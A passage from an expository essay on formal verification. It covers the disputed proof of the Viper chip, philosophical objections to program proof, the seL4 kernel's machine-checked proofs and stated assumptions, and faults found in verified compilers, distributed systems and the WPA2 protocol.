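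She derived the effect of every kind of instruction from the corrected description, in more than seven million inferences. The last task was to prove that these effects matched the top-level specification. For example, the top-level specification of addition extends each 32-bit word to 33 bits by copying its sign bit, adds the two, and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum. The block model adds the 32-bit words directly and also keeps the lowest 32 bits. Copying the sign bit adds either 0 or 2³² to a word's unsigned value, so the two sums can differ only by a multiple of 2³², which doesn't affect the lowest 32 bits.

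That argument takes a few lines on paper, but proving it in HOL would have required first building a library of theorems about strings of bits. Other cases were harder to judge. Cohn had limited resources, so she stopped there and gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

RSRE checked the gates against the block model using a method it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a single simulation with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. RSRE ran more than 6,000 such patterns and found errors in early circuit designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But nobody proved that the patterns covered every case. The method also works badly for arithmetic, since checking the carry output of an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns,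 which is about 64 for 4 bits and 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit. In 1989 it repeated the low-level checks on a later version of Viper with a better tool, which confirmed everything except some comparators with too many inputs to analyse.

Even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered some of the features that made Viper attractive for dangerous work. The top-level specification omits resetting the processor and stopping it when the memory fails to respond. It also never relates 32-bit words to signed integers. Brock and Hunt imagine a programmer who wants to prove that, if the overflow flag is off after an addition, the result c equals a + b as signed integers. The programmer cannot state this theorem without adding to the specification.

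Brock and Hunt concluded that RSRE had verified Viper in the traditional engineering sense, with extensive simulation and informal checks, but not formally. Their employer, Computational Logic of Austin, Texas, was developing its own verified processor and so had some interest in what they concluded. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion, and MacKenzie reports that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of Brock and Hunt's draft.

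### The claim of proof goes to court

RSRE's main account of Viper, from the end of 1986, began by claiming a proof down to the logic gates but went on to say that part of the proof was unfinished. Advertisements left out this qualification, and one promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The technical press was just as enthusiastic, and *New Scientist* called Viper "the mathematically perfect chip".

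Charter Technologies, a small company in Worcester, obtained a licence in January 1988 to sell Viper technology. That April a defence minister told Parliament that he expected Viper to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Sales disappointed Charter. Potential customers preferred processors they already knew, including their bugs, and Viper was too slow for many uses. Trouble over the proof followed. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that an Australian company using Viper to control railway crossings was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Windley (1990) passed the article on to HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Charter claimed that nobody had shown it Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until mid-1989.

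In January 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case. In April, while the case was still open, the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software, which stated that "rigorous arguments" of the kind found in scientific journals were no substitute for formal proofs. On 23 May a minister answering questions about Viper said that theoreticians were debating how far it was proved, that no errors had come to light in its design, and that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using it (Hansard, 1991). His statement about errors is defensible for the manufactured chips, but Cohn had found errors in two of the formal descriptions.

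Charter was in liquidation by June 1991, according to Hansard. The case never reached a hearing, so no court has ruled on whether Viper's chain of reasoning was a proof. In 1987, MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted that a court would soon have to decide what a mathematical proof is. MacKenzie later predicted lawsuits over the rules of logic, such as the law of the excluded middle, which HOL uses and some mathematicians reject for infinite sets.

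After the litigation stopped, Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, defended the claim of proof. He argued that if only derivations checked by theorem provers count, then most of mathematics is unproved. This argument has some force for the steps that RSRE argued informally. It doesn't help with the block model, because Cohn had reported that some of the additions, subtractions and comparisons there were neither obviously correct nor obviously incorrect, and mathematicians would not accept that as a proof either.

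### Proof as a social process

Thomas was drawing on an argument that had divided computer scientists since the 1970s. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, denied that verification could do for programs what proof does for mathematics. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A mathematical proof on its own gives only weak grounds for believing a theorem.
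2. Mathematicians become confident in a theorem when others read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise the result and use it elsewhere.
3. Proofs of programs are so long and tedious that nobody does this with them.
4. So proofs of programs cannot earn the confidence that mathematicians have in established theorems.

De Millo and colleagues had plenty of evidence that a single proof can be unreliable. Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. More recently, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs keep changing and need complicated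 specifications, which makes verification hard to justify and manage.

The paper began as a conference contribution in 1977, and the journal later printed letters about it as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). MacKenzie quotes one critic who did not believe that the correctness of a theorem should be decided "by a general election". Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages, but he agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing and wanted short ones that people could understand. The dispute has lasted for decades. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) wrote that the paper was to appear in a collection of classics, and that a colleague of the editor had complained of its "polemical overreach".

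Viper provides evidence on both sides. Cullyer's hand proof was wrong, and Cohn's machine proof exposed the error through a million inferences that nobody would want to read. De Millo and colleagues could answer that a hand proof in a laboratory report had only begun the process they describe. Still, part of that process is checking steps, which a machine does more reliably than a tired referee.

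People still have to judge whether the specification is right, as Cohn's interchanged lines showed, but it is far shorter than the proof, so they can concentrate on reading it. They can also discuss a machine proof with one another. Cohn's report on the block model gave enough detail for others to attempt the proof again, in HOL or another system. She also favoured a standard format for finished proofs, so that a different program at another site could check them. These measures restore some of the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible, and they matter even more for recent AI-written proofs in mathematics that are too long for people to read.

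### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

Better checking does not touch the objection of the philosopher James Fetzer. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, accused the field of using one word for two different things. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Deductive proof applies to logical structures, and an algorithm is a logical structure.
2. A program is a causal model of an algorithm, and when a machine runs it, the result depends on physical events.
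3. No deduction can guarantee physical events.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

A proof of binary search remains valid even if a wire in the processor breaks. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

Many researchers were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's goals, arguing that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. That argument fairly defends researchers like Hoare, who had stated the conditions on his results in 1969, but not Viper's advertisers, who had claimed a proof about the chip.

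Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) offered a shorter rebuttal. It considers a real program with a specification equivalent to "true", which everything satisfies. A single step of logic proves that the program meets this specification, so verifying real programs is possible. This refutes the claim that nobody can prove anything about a running program. But a specification that everything satisfies excludes no behaviour, so the argument does not refute Fetzer's point about guaranteeing performance.

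Engineers can accept Fetzer's conclusion and still find proof useful if they state their assumptions about the hardware and test them separately. Kershaw did so in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report. He agreed with Fetzer that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim to have proved a physical device correct, and wrote that his team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. Two companies made Viper chips by different processes, and a later version could run in pairs that halted if their results differed. Pairing protects against a broken chip, but proof is still useful against design faults, because a fault shared by both chips makes them give the same wrong result.

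Fetzer doubted that deduction could establish how the machine running a program would behave. Brian Cantwell Smith had raised a wider problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), one that remains even if the machine works perfectly. He argued that correctness is always relative to a model, and that nothing proves the model fits the world, because a proof connects one formal description to another and the world is not one. A program can therefore satisfy its specification and still do harm if the specification describes the program's surroundings wrongly.

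Cohn came to a similar view from her work on Viper. She wrote that verification involves two models, one of what the designers intended and one of the chip. Logic can connect the models to each other but not to the intention or the chip itself. For Viper, even the informal connections were weak, because the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents than the verifiers. According to *VIPER project*, a review in NASA's archive, most of the project's problems arose at the interfaces between formalisms, including the one between the English description and the HOL specification.

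Cohn called the relation between model and device "uncheckable". That is right if checking means proof, but too strong if checking includes gathering evidence. Engineers can measure a chip and compare the results with the model's predictions, and designers can read a formal description and spot mistakes. She recommended more readable specifications, more detailed models of hardware and a common language for designers, verifiers and manufacturers, all of which would make a mismatch between the model and the device easier to notice.

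### A priori correctness as a conditional

Hoare's claim about deducing a program's behaviour from its text survives the dispute only in a weaker form. Let E be the empirical assumptions, including the assumption that the formal description fits the actual device, and let P be the specification. A proof establishes

E → P

or "if E is true, so is P", before any run takes place. No amount of logic can show that E is true of a particular machine.

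Cohn's analysis of Viper's block model shows, roughly, that the registers change in the way she derived if four conditions hold: the chip behaves as the block model describes, no error is being signalled when an instruction starts, the time-out counter is not at its maximum, and nobody resets the processor before the instruction ends. If somebody resets it partway through, this conditional statement is still true, but it implies nothing about the registers.

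The conditional also helps in estimating risk. If the derivation is valid, P can fail only when some part of E is false, so the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities that each part is false. If E consists of five assumptions, each with a one in a thousand chance of being false, the probability of failure is at most five in a thousand. Testing can then concentrate on the assumptions instead of sampling runs of the program. But nobody can estimate the risk from an unnoticed assumption, such as Bentley's assumption that the sum would fit.

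Safety also depends on things that a proof of the design doesn't cover. Cohn, who disclaimed any expertise in reliability, guessed that the abstract correctness of a design contributed relatively little to safety at the time, compared with staff training, communication and mechanical parts. She wanted anyone who calls a system "verified" to state which descriptions the proof compares, which features it omits and which assumptions it makes. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel later did this for their own proof.

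## The seL4 operating-system kernel: a machine-checked proof and its assumptions

An operating-system kernel is the software that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to memory and devices. It decides which program runs next, what memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. Because the hardware does not restrict the kernel, a single fault in it can corrupt or expose any program on the machine. Even a perfect proof of Naur's text formatter would have to assume that the kernel does not corrupt the formatter's memory.

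Designers of microkernels try to limit this danger by keeping the privileged code short and running services such as device drivers as ordinary programs, where a fault does less damage. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales designed the seL4 microkernel with proof in mind. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the result to security properties and to the compiled program.

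Programs on seL4 get their authority from capabilities. A capability is an entry in a protected table that refers to an object, such as a page of memory or a message endpoint, and permits certain operations on it. Five of the kernel's six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only lets a program give up the processor.

### From the abstract specification to the C code

The researchers wrote three descriptions of the kernel for the 2009 proof and linked them in the proof assistant Isabelle.

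| Description | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The effect of each system call, with some choices left open | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | The algorithms and data structures | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C implementation | The code that runs | 8,700 lines of C, or 15,000 lines once in Isabelle |

The kernel developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, that both they and the proof experts could read. They linked it to a hardware simulator and ran ordinary programs on it long before the C code existed. They then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, because a Haskell program needs a support system much bigger than seL4 and pauses to reclaim memory. Nobody has to trust the translation from Haskell to Isabelle, because the proof connects the translated text, rather than the prototype,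 to the C code.

The abstract specification uses 32-bit machine words instead of unbounded integers in most places. The model of C represents memory as plain bytes and includes the sizes of types and arithmetic on addresses. The proof therefore has to deal with overflow, which Bentley missed in his argument about binary search.

### Refinement

A detailed description C refines an abstract description A if every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of A:

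behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)

A behaviour is a sequence of states, and the states of C and A have to agree only in the part visible to user programs. C may have fewer behaviours than A, but none that A does not allow. If A permits several results for an operation, for example, C can always return the same one.

Behaviours can be endless, so the researchers compared the descriptions one step at a time, a method called forward simulation. It needs a relation R between abstract states σ and concrete states s, where R(σ, s) means that σ and s describe the same situation. The proof has to establish the following for every concrete step:

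if R(σ, s) and C can go from s to s′, then A can go from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)

If the two descriptions start in matching states, their states also match after one step, therefore after two, and so on. This is loop-invariant reasoning applied to pairs of states.

The abstract and executable specifications describe the scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, in different levels of detail. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the kernel can pause and resume. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. It dequeues each thread it finds that cannot run, and switches to the first one that can. If it finds none, it switches to the idle thread.

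Suppose the machine has three threads besides the idle one. Disk has priority 9 and is waiting for a message, but it is still in its queue. Editor has priority 5 and Backup has priority 3, and both are ready. The abstract state σ records which threads are ready and which is current. The concrete state s records these facts and the queues. R(σ, s) holds if the two states agree on the facts they share.

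The concrete scheduler reaches Disk, which cannot run, and removes it from the queue. It then reaches Editor and switches to it. The abstract scheduler can match this step by picking Editor from the set {Editor, Backup}. Afterwards Editor is current in both descriptions. The queues have changed, but σ has no queues to compare, so R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the programmer had forgotten to check whether a thread can run, the concrete scheduler would have switched to Disk. No abstract step leads to that state, so the proof would have failed there.

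The same method links the executable specification to the C code, which represents a queue as a chain of pointers. A C scheduler that searched from the lowest priority upwards would pick Backup. The abstract specification allows that choice but the executable one does not, so the second proof would fail. Refinement is transitive, so the two proofs together show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

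The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a scheduler that always idled would satisfy this part of it, much as a square of zeros satisfied Gerhart's specification. The researchers left the choice open so that they could change the scheduling policy later. But anyone who relies on priorities needs the executable specification.

### Invariants over the whole kernel

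The scheduling example assumed that the pointers in a queue lead to real threads. The researchers proved more than 150 such facts, called invariants, which took about 80 percent of the effort of linking the abstract and executable specifications. A stray write from anywhere in the kernel could break an invariant about a queue, so proving it involves more than the functions that handle queues.

One group of invariants justifies a shortcut in the reuse of memory. Before the kernel reuses a block, nothing may still refer to the objects in it. Searching all of memory for such references would be slow. The kernel instead keeps a tree that records which capabilities derive from which, and checks only whether the capability for the block has any descendants. Slightly simplified, the argument that this local check is enough runs as follows:

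1. Any capability that refers to an object in the block is a descendant of the block's own capability. If there are no descendants, there are no such capabilities.
2. Any object that contains references to other objects has a capability somewhere. So the objects in the block contain no references.
3. If an object x refers to an object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly. So no object anywhere refers to an object in the block.

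The proof models user programs as steps that can make any change to the memory they can access, so it covers malicious programs as well as careless ones. If the assumptions hold, no system call can make the kernel crash, follow a null pointer or loop forever, whatever arguments a program passes.

### From C to machine code

In 2009 the researchers had to assume that the compiler was correct. They later tried CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, and the kernel crashed. Their instructions to the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces together, had relied on GCC compiler behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. They fixed this easily. The deeper problem was that kernel programmers deliberately break the C standard in places, for instance by turning integers into memory addresses, and the researchers understood CompCert's correctness theorem to cover only programs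 that obey the standard.

They therefore compared GCC's output with the C code directly. A tool translates each C function and its machine code into a common notation, and two automatic solvers, Z3 and Sonolar, try to prove that the machine code refines the C function. The tool takes the meaning of each instruction from a model of the ARM processor that researchers at Cambridge had tested extensively against real chips. An error in GCC now matters only if this tool misses it.

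With GCC's optimisation level 1, the method succeeded for every function in the original proof except those the researchers had already assumed correct. At level 2, which they normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Anyone who wanted the stronger guarantee in 2014 therefore had to accept a slower kernel. Level 1 typically reduced speed by 15 to 25 percent. The reduction was 38 percent on the optimised route for messages, which the binary proof did not cover at either level.

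### What the proof cost and what it found

Klein and colleagues published their effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools, language models and libraries | 9 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof from C to machine code | 2 |
| Integrity and limits on authority | 0.6 |
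| Confidentiality | 3.4 |

The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years, nine times the effort of developing the kernel, but almost half of that went into tools that other projects can use. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, assuming the team already knew the method. Nobody had tested this estimate. The proof scripts for the two refinement steps came to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications together had grown to 480,000 lines.

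The cost was also reasonable by the standards of high-security software. Klein and colleagues put it at $362 per line of code for the kernel and the 2009 proof together. The rule of thumb for the second-highest grade of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security, was $1,000 per line, and that grade gives less assurance than seL4's proof. The 2009 paper had printed $10,000 per line, which the researchers later blamed on an "embarrassing typo", and had used it to calculate a cost of $87 million for a kernel of seL4's size. The corrected figure is less than three times seL4's cost per line, rather than about 28 times.

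Proving the link between the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of the changes fixed faults in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest only made the proof easier.

By the time the researchers started verifying the C code, student projects and work on an Intel version had revealed 16 faults in it. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update. For example, the ARM interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel compared the result with NULL. Several of these errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Comparing 144 with 16 somewhat understates what testing can find, because nobody had yet tested the C code as thoroughly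 as they would test a product. Still, the researchers found a surprising number of simple typing errors in the executable specification, which they had tested relatively well.

Verification slowed the kernel's message delivery only slightly. In 2009 an optimised code path that had not yet been verified delivered a message in 224 processor cycles, while a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly took 206. When the researchers verified this path, they found faults in a few unusual cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the figure to 259. Further optimisation brought the verified version down to 227.

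Twenty person-years has become the usual measure of how much work verification took before AI. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way when discussing proofs by AI agents that typically run to about 600,000 lines.

### Why a correct kernel can leak

The project's white paper, published by seL4, calls the kernel "bug free" with respect to its specification. That qualification matters, because a program can satisfy its specification perfectly and still reveal a secret. In 2014 Klein and colleagues gave a tiny example. One program owns a secret bit v2, and another can read a variable v1. The specification allows an operation to set v1 to either 0 or 1. Now consider this implementation:

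if v2 = 1 then v1 := 0 else v1 := 1

The specification permits both results, leaving a choice open as the abstract scheduler did, so the implementation refines it. But the implementation uses the secret, v2, to make that choice, so anyone who reads v1 learns v2.

The researchers therefore proved security properties as separate theorems. They begin with a policy p, which sorts the threads and objects into groups and lists what each group may do to the others. Write fits(p, s) if no program in state s has more authority than p gives it, and let s′ be the state after one step of the kernel. The theorem on authority is

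fits(p, s) → fits(p, s′)

so a program cannot gain authority beyond the policy. The policy must meet some conditions for this to hold. For example, it must not let one group pass capabilities to another, since authority could then spread.

Integrity means that a program changes only what the policy allows it to change. If r is the program on whose behalf the kernel is acting, the theorem is

fits(p, s) → changes(s, s′) ⊆ allowed(p, r)

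A computer might run a web browser and a program that stores encryption keys, under a policy that gives neither any authority over the other. The integrity theorem then implies that no system call from the browser can alter the stored keys. The theorem on authority implies that the policy still fits the system after each call, so the same reasoning covers every later call.

Confidentiality is harder to state because reading leaves no mark on the thing read. If the browser's memory changes, a comparison of s with s′ cannot show whether the new contents depend on a key. The theorem instead compares two possible runs. Let P be the observer and Q the group that is now running, and write s ≈P t if s and t agree in everything that P may observe. Roughly, the theorem is

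if s ≈P t, and s ≈Q t whenever information may flow from Q to P, then s′ ≈P t′

Suppose two states of the system differ only in a key held by the key store, which is 17 in one state and 42 in the other, and the policy allows no information flow between the key store and the browser. Whatever the key store does next, the browser observes the same thing in both runs, so its observations don't reveal which key is stored.

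The kernel that the researchers had proved correct in 2009 did not satisfy this theorem. Its scheduler's choice of the next program to run could depend on what other programs were doing, which could leak information from one group to another. The abstract specification permitted any choice, so the proof of functional correctness did not rule out this leak. The researchers changed the scheduler to give each group its turn in a fixed rotation, with priorities only inside a group. They also wrote a second version of the abstract specification that left no choices visible to user programs.

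The security proofs took much less work because functional correctness had already been proved. The researchers could work with the abstract specification and carry the results down to the C code by refinement. The proofs of integrity and of the limits on authority together took 7.4 person-months. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months, but 18.5 of those went into removing the open choices and repairing the earlier proofs.

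These theorems narrow the specification gap, since "the browser cannot change the keys" is much closer to what a customer wants than 4,900 lines about system calls. They don't close it, because somebody still has to write the policy, and the theorems would also hold for a policy that lets the browser read the keys.

### The published assumptions

The seL4 researchers published the kind of list that Cohn had wanted with the 2009 proof and revised it in 2014. By then it contained the following:

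- The processor and memory work as the model describes.
- The hand-written assembly code is correct. It saves and restores a program's registers when the kernel starts and stops, and in 2009 it amounted to 600 lines.
- The kernel correctly clears the processor's caches and its stored address translations.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper starting state.
- The checking tool for machine code, its two solvers and the ARM model have no error that hides a fault.
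- For the security theorems, no device uses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor.
- Also for the security theorems, the system starts with the capabilities that the policy describes.
- For confidentiality, all interrupts except the timer's are off, and no group can destroy a resource that it shares with another.

The proof also depends on Isabelle being correct. The researchers consider the risk of an error there negligible, because Isabelle has a small proof-checking kernel and can export a proof for a separate, simple checker. That is reasonable for the proofs done in Isabelle, but the link to machine code relies on solvers that have no such kernel.

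Some of the other assumptions are easier to doubt. The researchers' model assumes that interrupts never arrive once the kernel has switched them off, but on one development board they often did. If the model were right, the code that handles such interrupts could never run and should be removed, but it was needed on that board. The researchers pointed out that they could add the faulty behaviour to the model and then prove that the kernel raises an alarm.

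The confidentiality conditions also limit how people can use the kernel. With interrupts off, a device driver must repeatedly check its device for events. That, or the ban on direct memory access, would be impractical for many systems, and the confidentiality theorem then does not apply to them, though the proof of functional correctness still does.

The models used in the proofs all omit time, the contents of the caches and any undocumented features of the chip. Because time is missing, the confidentiality theorem offers almost no protection against a program that learns a secret by measuring how long something takes. If the kernel read cache contents or other hidden state and passed it on to a program, this would show up in the proof as an unexplained choice. But the proof cannot reveal that two programs are communicating through hidden state the kernel never touches.

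The models also leave out time, which matters for safety. The 2009 proof shows that every system call finishes, but not how soon. When the researchers analysed the machine code with a separate timing tool, they found that an interrupt might have to wait about a second. They redesigned parts of the kernel and cut the calculated limit to 481 microseconds, while the longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds. The calculated limit depends on facts about loops that people worked out by hand, and in 2014 some of the redesigned code still had no proof.

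The proofs also apply only to certain processors. In 2014 they covered the kernel on single-core ARMv6 and ARMv7 chips. The Intel x86 version had no proof. A separate formal argument extended much of the functional correctness result to an experimental multicore version. A customer who reads that seL4 is verified therefore has to check which processor, configuration and theorem the claim covers.

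### Keeping the proof up to date

seL4's researchers maintained its proofs as the kernel changed. After every change to the code, an automatic check reruns all the Isabelle proofs and reports which ones no longer hold. This addresses De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection that real programs keep changing.

Some repairs take much more work than others. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of proof work. Reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message once and are then deleted, affected less than 5 percent of the code. But they broke many invariants about how capabilities are created and deleted, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The work therefore depends more on how many invariants a change breaks than on how much code it affects.

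AI agents might take over some of this work, but recent tests suggest that they find invariants difficult too. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects in Lean, each with several modules, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27. Many of the failures involved invariants that span several modules. In these cases, the agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of first building a library of shared lemmas.

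## Faults found in software that had been verified

In 1976 Gerhart and Yelowitz collected errors from programs that people had proved correct by hand. Later researchers looked for faults in software with machine-checked proofs, where an invalid step is much less likely. They had to examine the project's own code that no proof covers, as well as the statement, the assumptions and the inference. Most verified programs contain some unproved code, usually to read input, write files or communicate over a network.

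### CompCert and a generator of random programs

CompCert, the compiler that seL4's researchers tried, translates C into assembly language and has a machine-checked proof in Rocq. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, put the first verified version at 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years of work. In simplified form, the theorem for a C program p and an assembly program a is

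if compile(p) = OK(a), then behaviours(a) ⊆ behaviours(p)

as long as p does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined. This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, because it would never return OK, so people still have to try the compiler out to learn whether it is useful. The theorem also covers only the middle of the process. Other code first reads the C text and works out the type of each expression, and at the end an assembler and a linker turn the result into a file that the computer can run.

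Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Nobody knows what a random program should print, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one in the minority. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow, and 52 cases where a compiler may choose between options. The method works only if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith has to keep all of these from affecting it.

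In three years the researchers reported more than 325 new faults, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Two of the wrong-code faults in GCC and nine of those in LLVM appeared even at the lowest optimisation setting.

CompCert's first wrong-code fault came from this function:

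```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The C standard requires a signed comparison here. The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give that result, because −1 would become 4,294,967,295. This fault and five similar ones were in CompCert's unverified front end. The compiler's main developer responded by extending the proof to the implicit conversions that had caused trouble.

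Two more faults came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold a value below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler to reject such values, and it did, so no faulty program resulted.

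After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong-code faults in the verified middle of CompCert, where the compiler transforms and optimises the program. All the other compilers had faults in that part. The contrast is good evidence for the proof because Csmith's designers built it to test these transformations. It is not evidence about programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, because Csmith did not generate any.

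### Three verified distributed systems

The PowerPC fault arose where verified code passed its output to an unverified assembler. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report that most of the faults they found were at similar boundaries. They audited three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi were meant to show that clients see only results that a single server could have given. Chapar's proof concerned a weaker property, causal consistency, under which nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause.

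The auditors read the code and specifications, guessed which assumptions might be false, and tested their guesses. They also wrote a tool that makes the network reorder or duplicate packets and makes disk operations fail. Whenever they found a fault in one system they looked for it in the others, and they reported their findings to the developers. They found 16 faults:

| System | Size | Specification | Proof tools | Interface code |
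|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 54,000 lines of Rocq and OCaml | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 20,000 lines of Rocq and OCaml | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Interface code connects the verified part of a system to the network and the disk. Verdi's interface code treated each read from a network connection as a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also deleted the old copy of its saved data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost everything in the old copy. Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a packet twice or not at all. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A client could then read a reply but not the request it answered, which violates causal consistency. Chapar's developers correctly replied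 that their theorem guarantees causal consistency if the network behaves as their model describes, but their own interface code used a network that does not.

One of Verdi's faults occurred in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function builds a list of the entries that a lagging server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them and the program crashed. Fonseca and colleagues counted this as an interface fault, but it could equally count as a false assumption, because the proof treated memory as unlimited, much as Bentley's proof treated integers.

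IronFleet's specification had a fault that did not affect the running system. Networks can duplicate requests, and IronFleet's server detected the duplicates and carried out each request once, but the specification did not require this. The auditors changed seven lines of code to disable the detection, and the proof still succeeded when they reran the verifier. A bank's server verified against such a specification could make the same payment twice. The developers confirmed the omission but did not accept that it was a fault. They said they had known about it, and that their understanding of the consistency property did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the source code to warn users.

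Chapar had a simpler fault of this kind in a sample client program, which was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post about a new photo can also see the photo. The program mistakenly tested the post instead of the photo, inside a branch that runs only when the post is visible. The check could never fail, so the proof that it always succeeded did not show that the photo was visible.

The most alarming faults were in IronFleet's proof tools. Its build program ran the Dafny verifier on each file and read its messages. If Z3, the solver Dafny uses, crashed, Dafny printed one message about the files and a second about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the first and reported success, so it would have accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The auditors noticed because IronFleet's distribution included 32-bit libraries for a 64-bit copy of Z3, which made Z3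 crash every time it started. Testing the build program on an assertion of "false" would have revealed the problem immediately, but a careful study of Z3's or Dafny's logic would not have, because neither was at fault.

The auditors found none of the 16 faults in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on the order of requests, although they searched there for more than eight months. They counted 12 protocol faults in a year of fault reports from four unverified systems of the same kind, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. They warned against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems had far more features and users. But the verified parts were among the hardest to program, so the absence of known faults in them suggests that the proofs worked.

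Nine of the eleven interface faults made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had proved only safety properties, which a stopped server does not violate. IronFleet's developers had also proved liveness and that messages always fit into a network packet. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts, and the audit found no interface faults in it.

### WPA2: two true theorems and an attack

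The gap in IronFleet harmed nobody, because the program did more than its specification required, but a gap in the verification of WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks, put users at risk. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it and the access point agree on a fresh session key by exchanging four messages, called a handshake. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the session key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

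In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which resets counters whose values the encryption must never repeat. The attack violates neither of the properties proved in 2005, since the attacker does not learn the session key, and the device and the access point are who they claim to be. Vanhoef and Piessens made clear that rechecking the proof would not have revealed the flaw.

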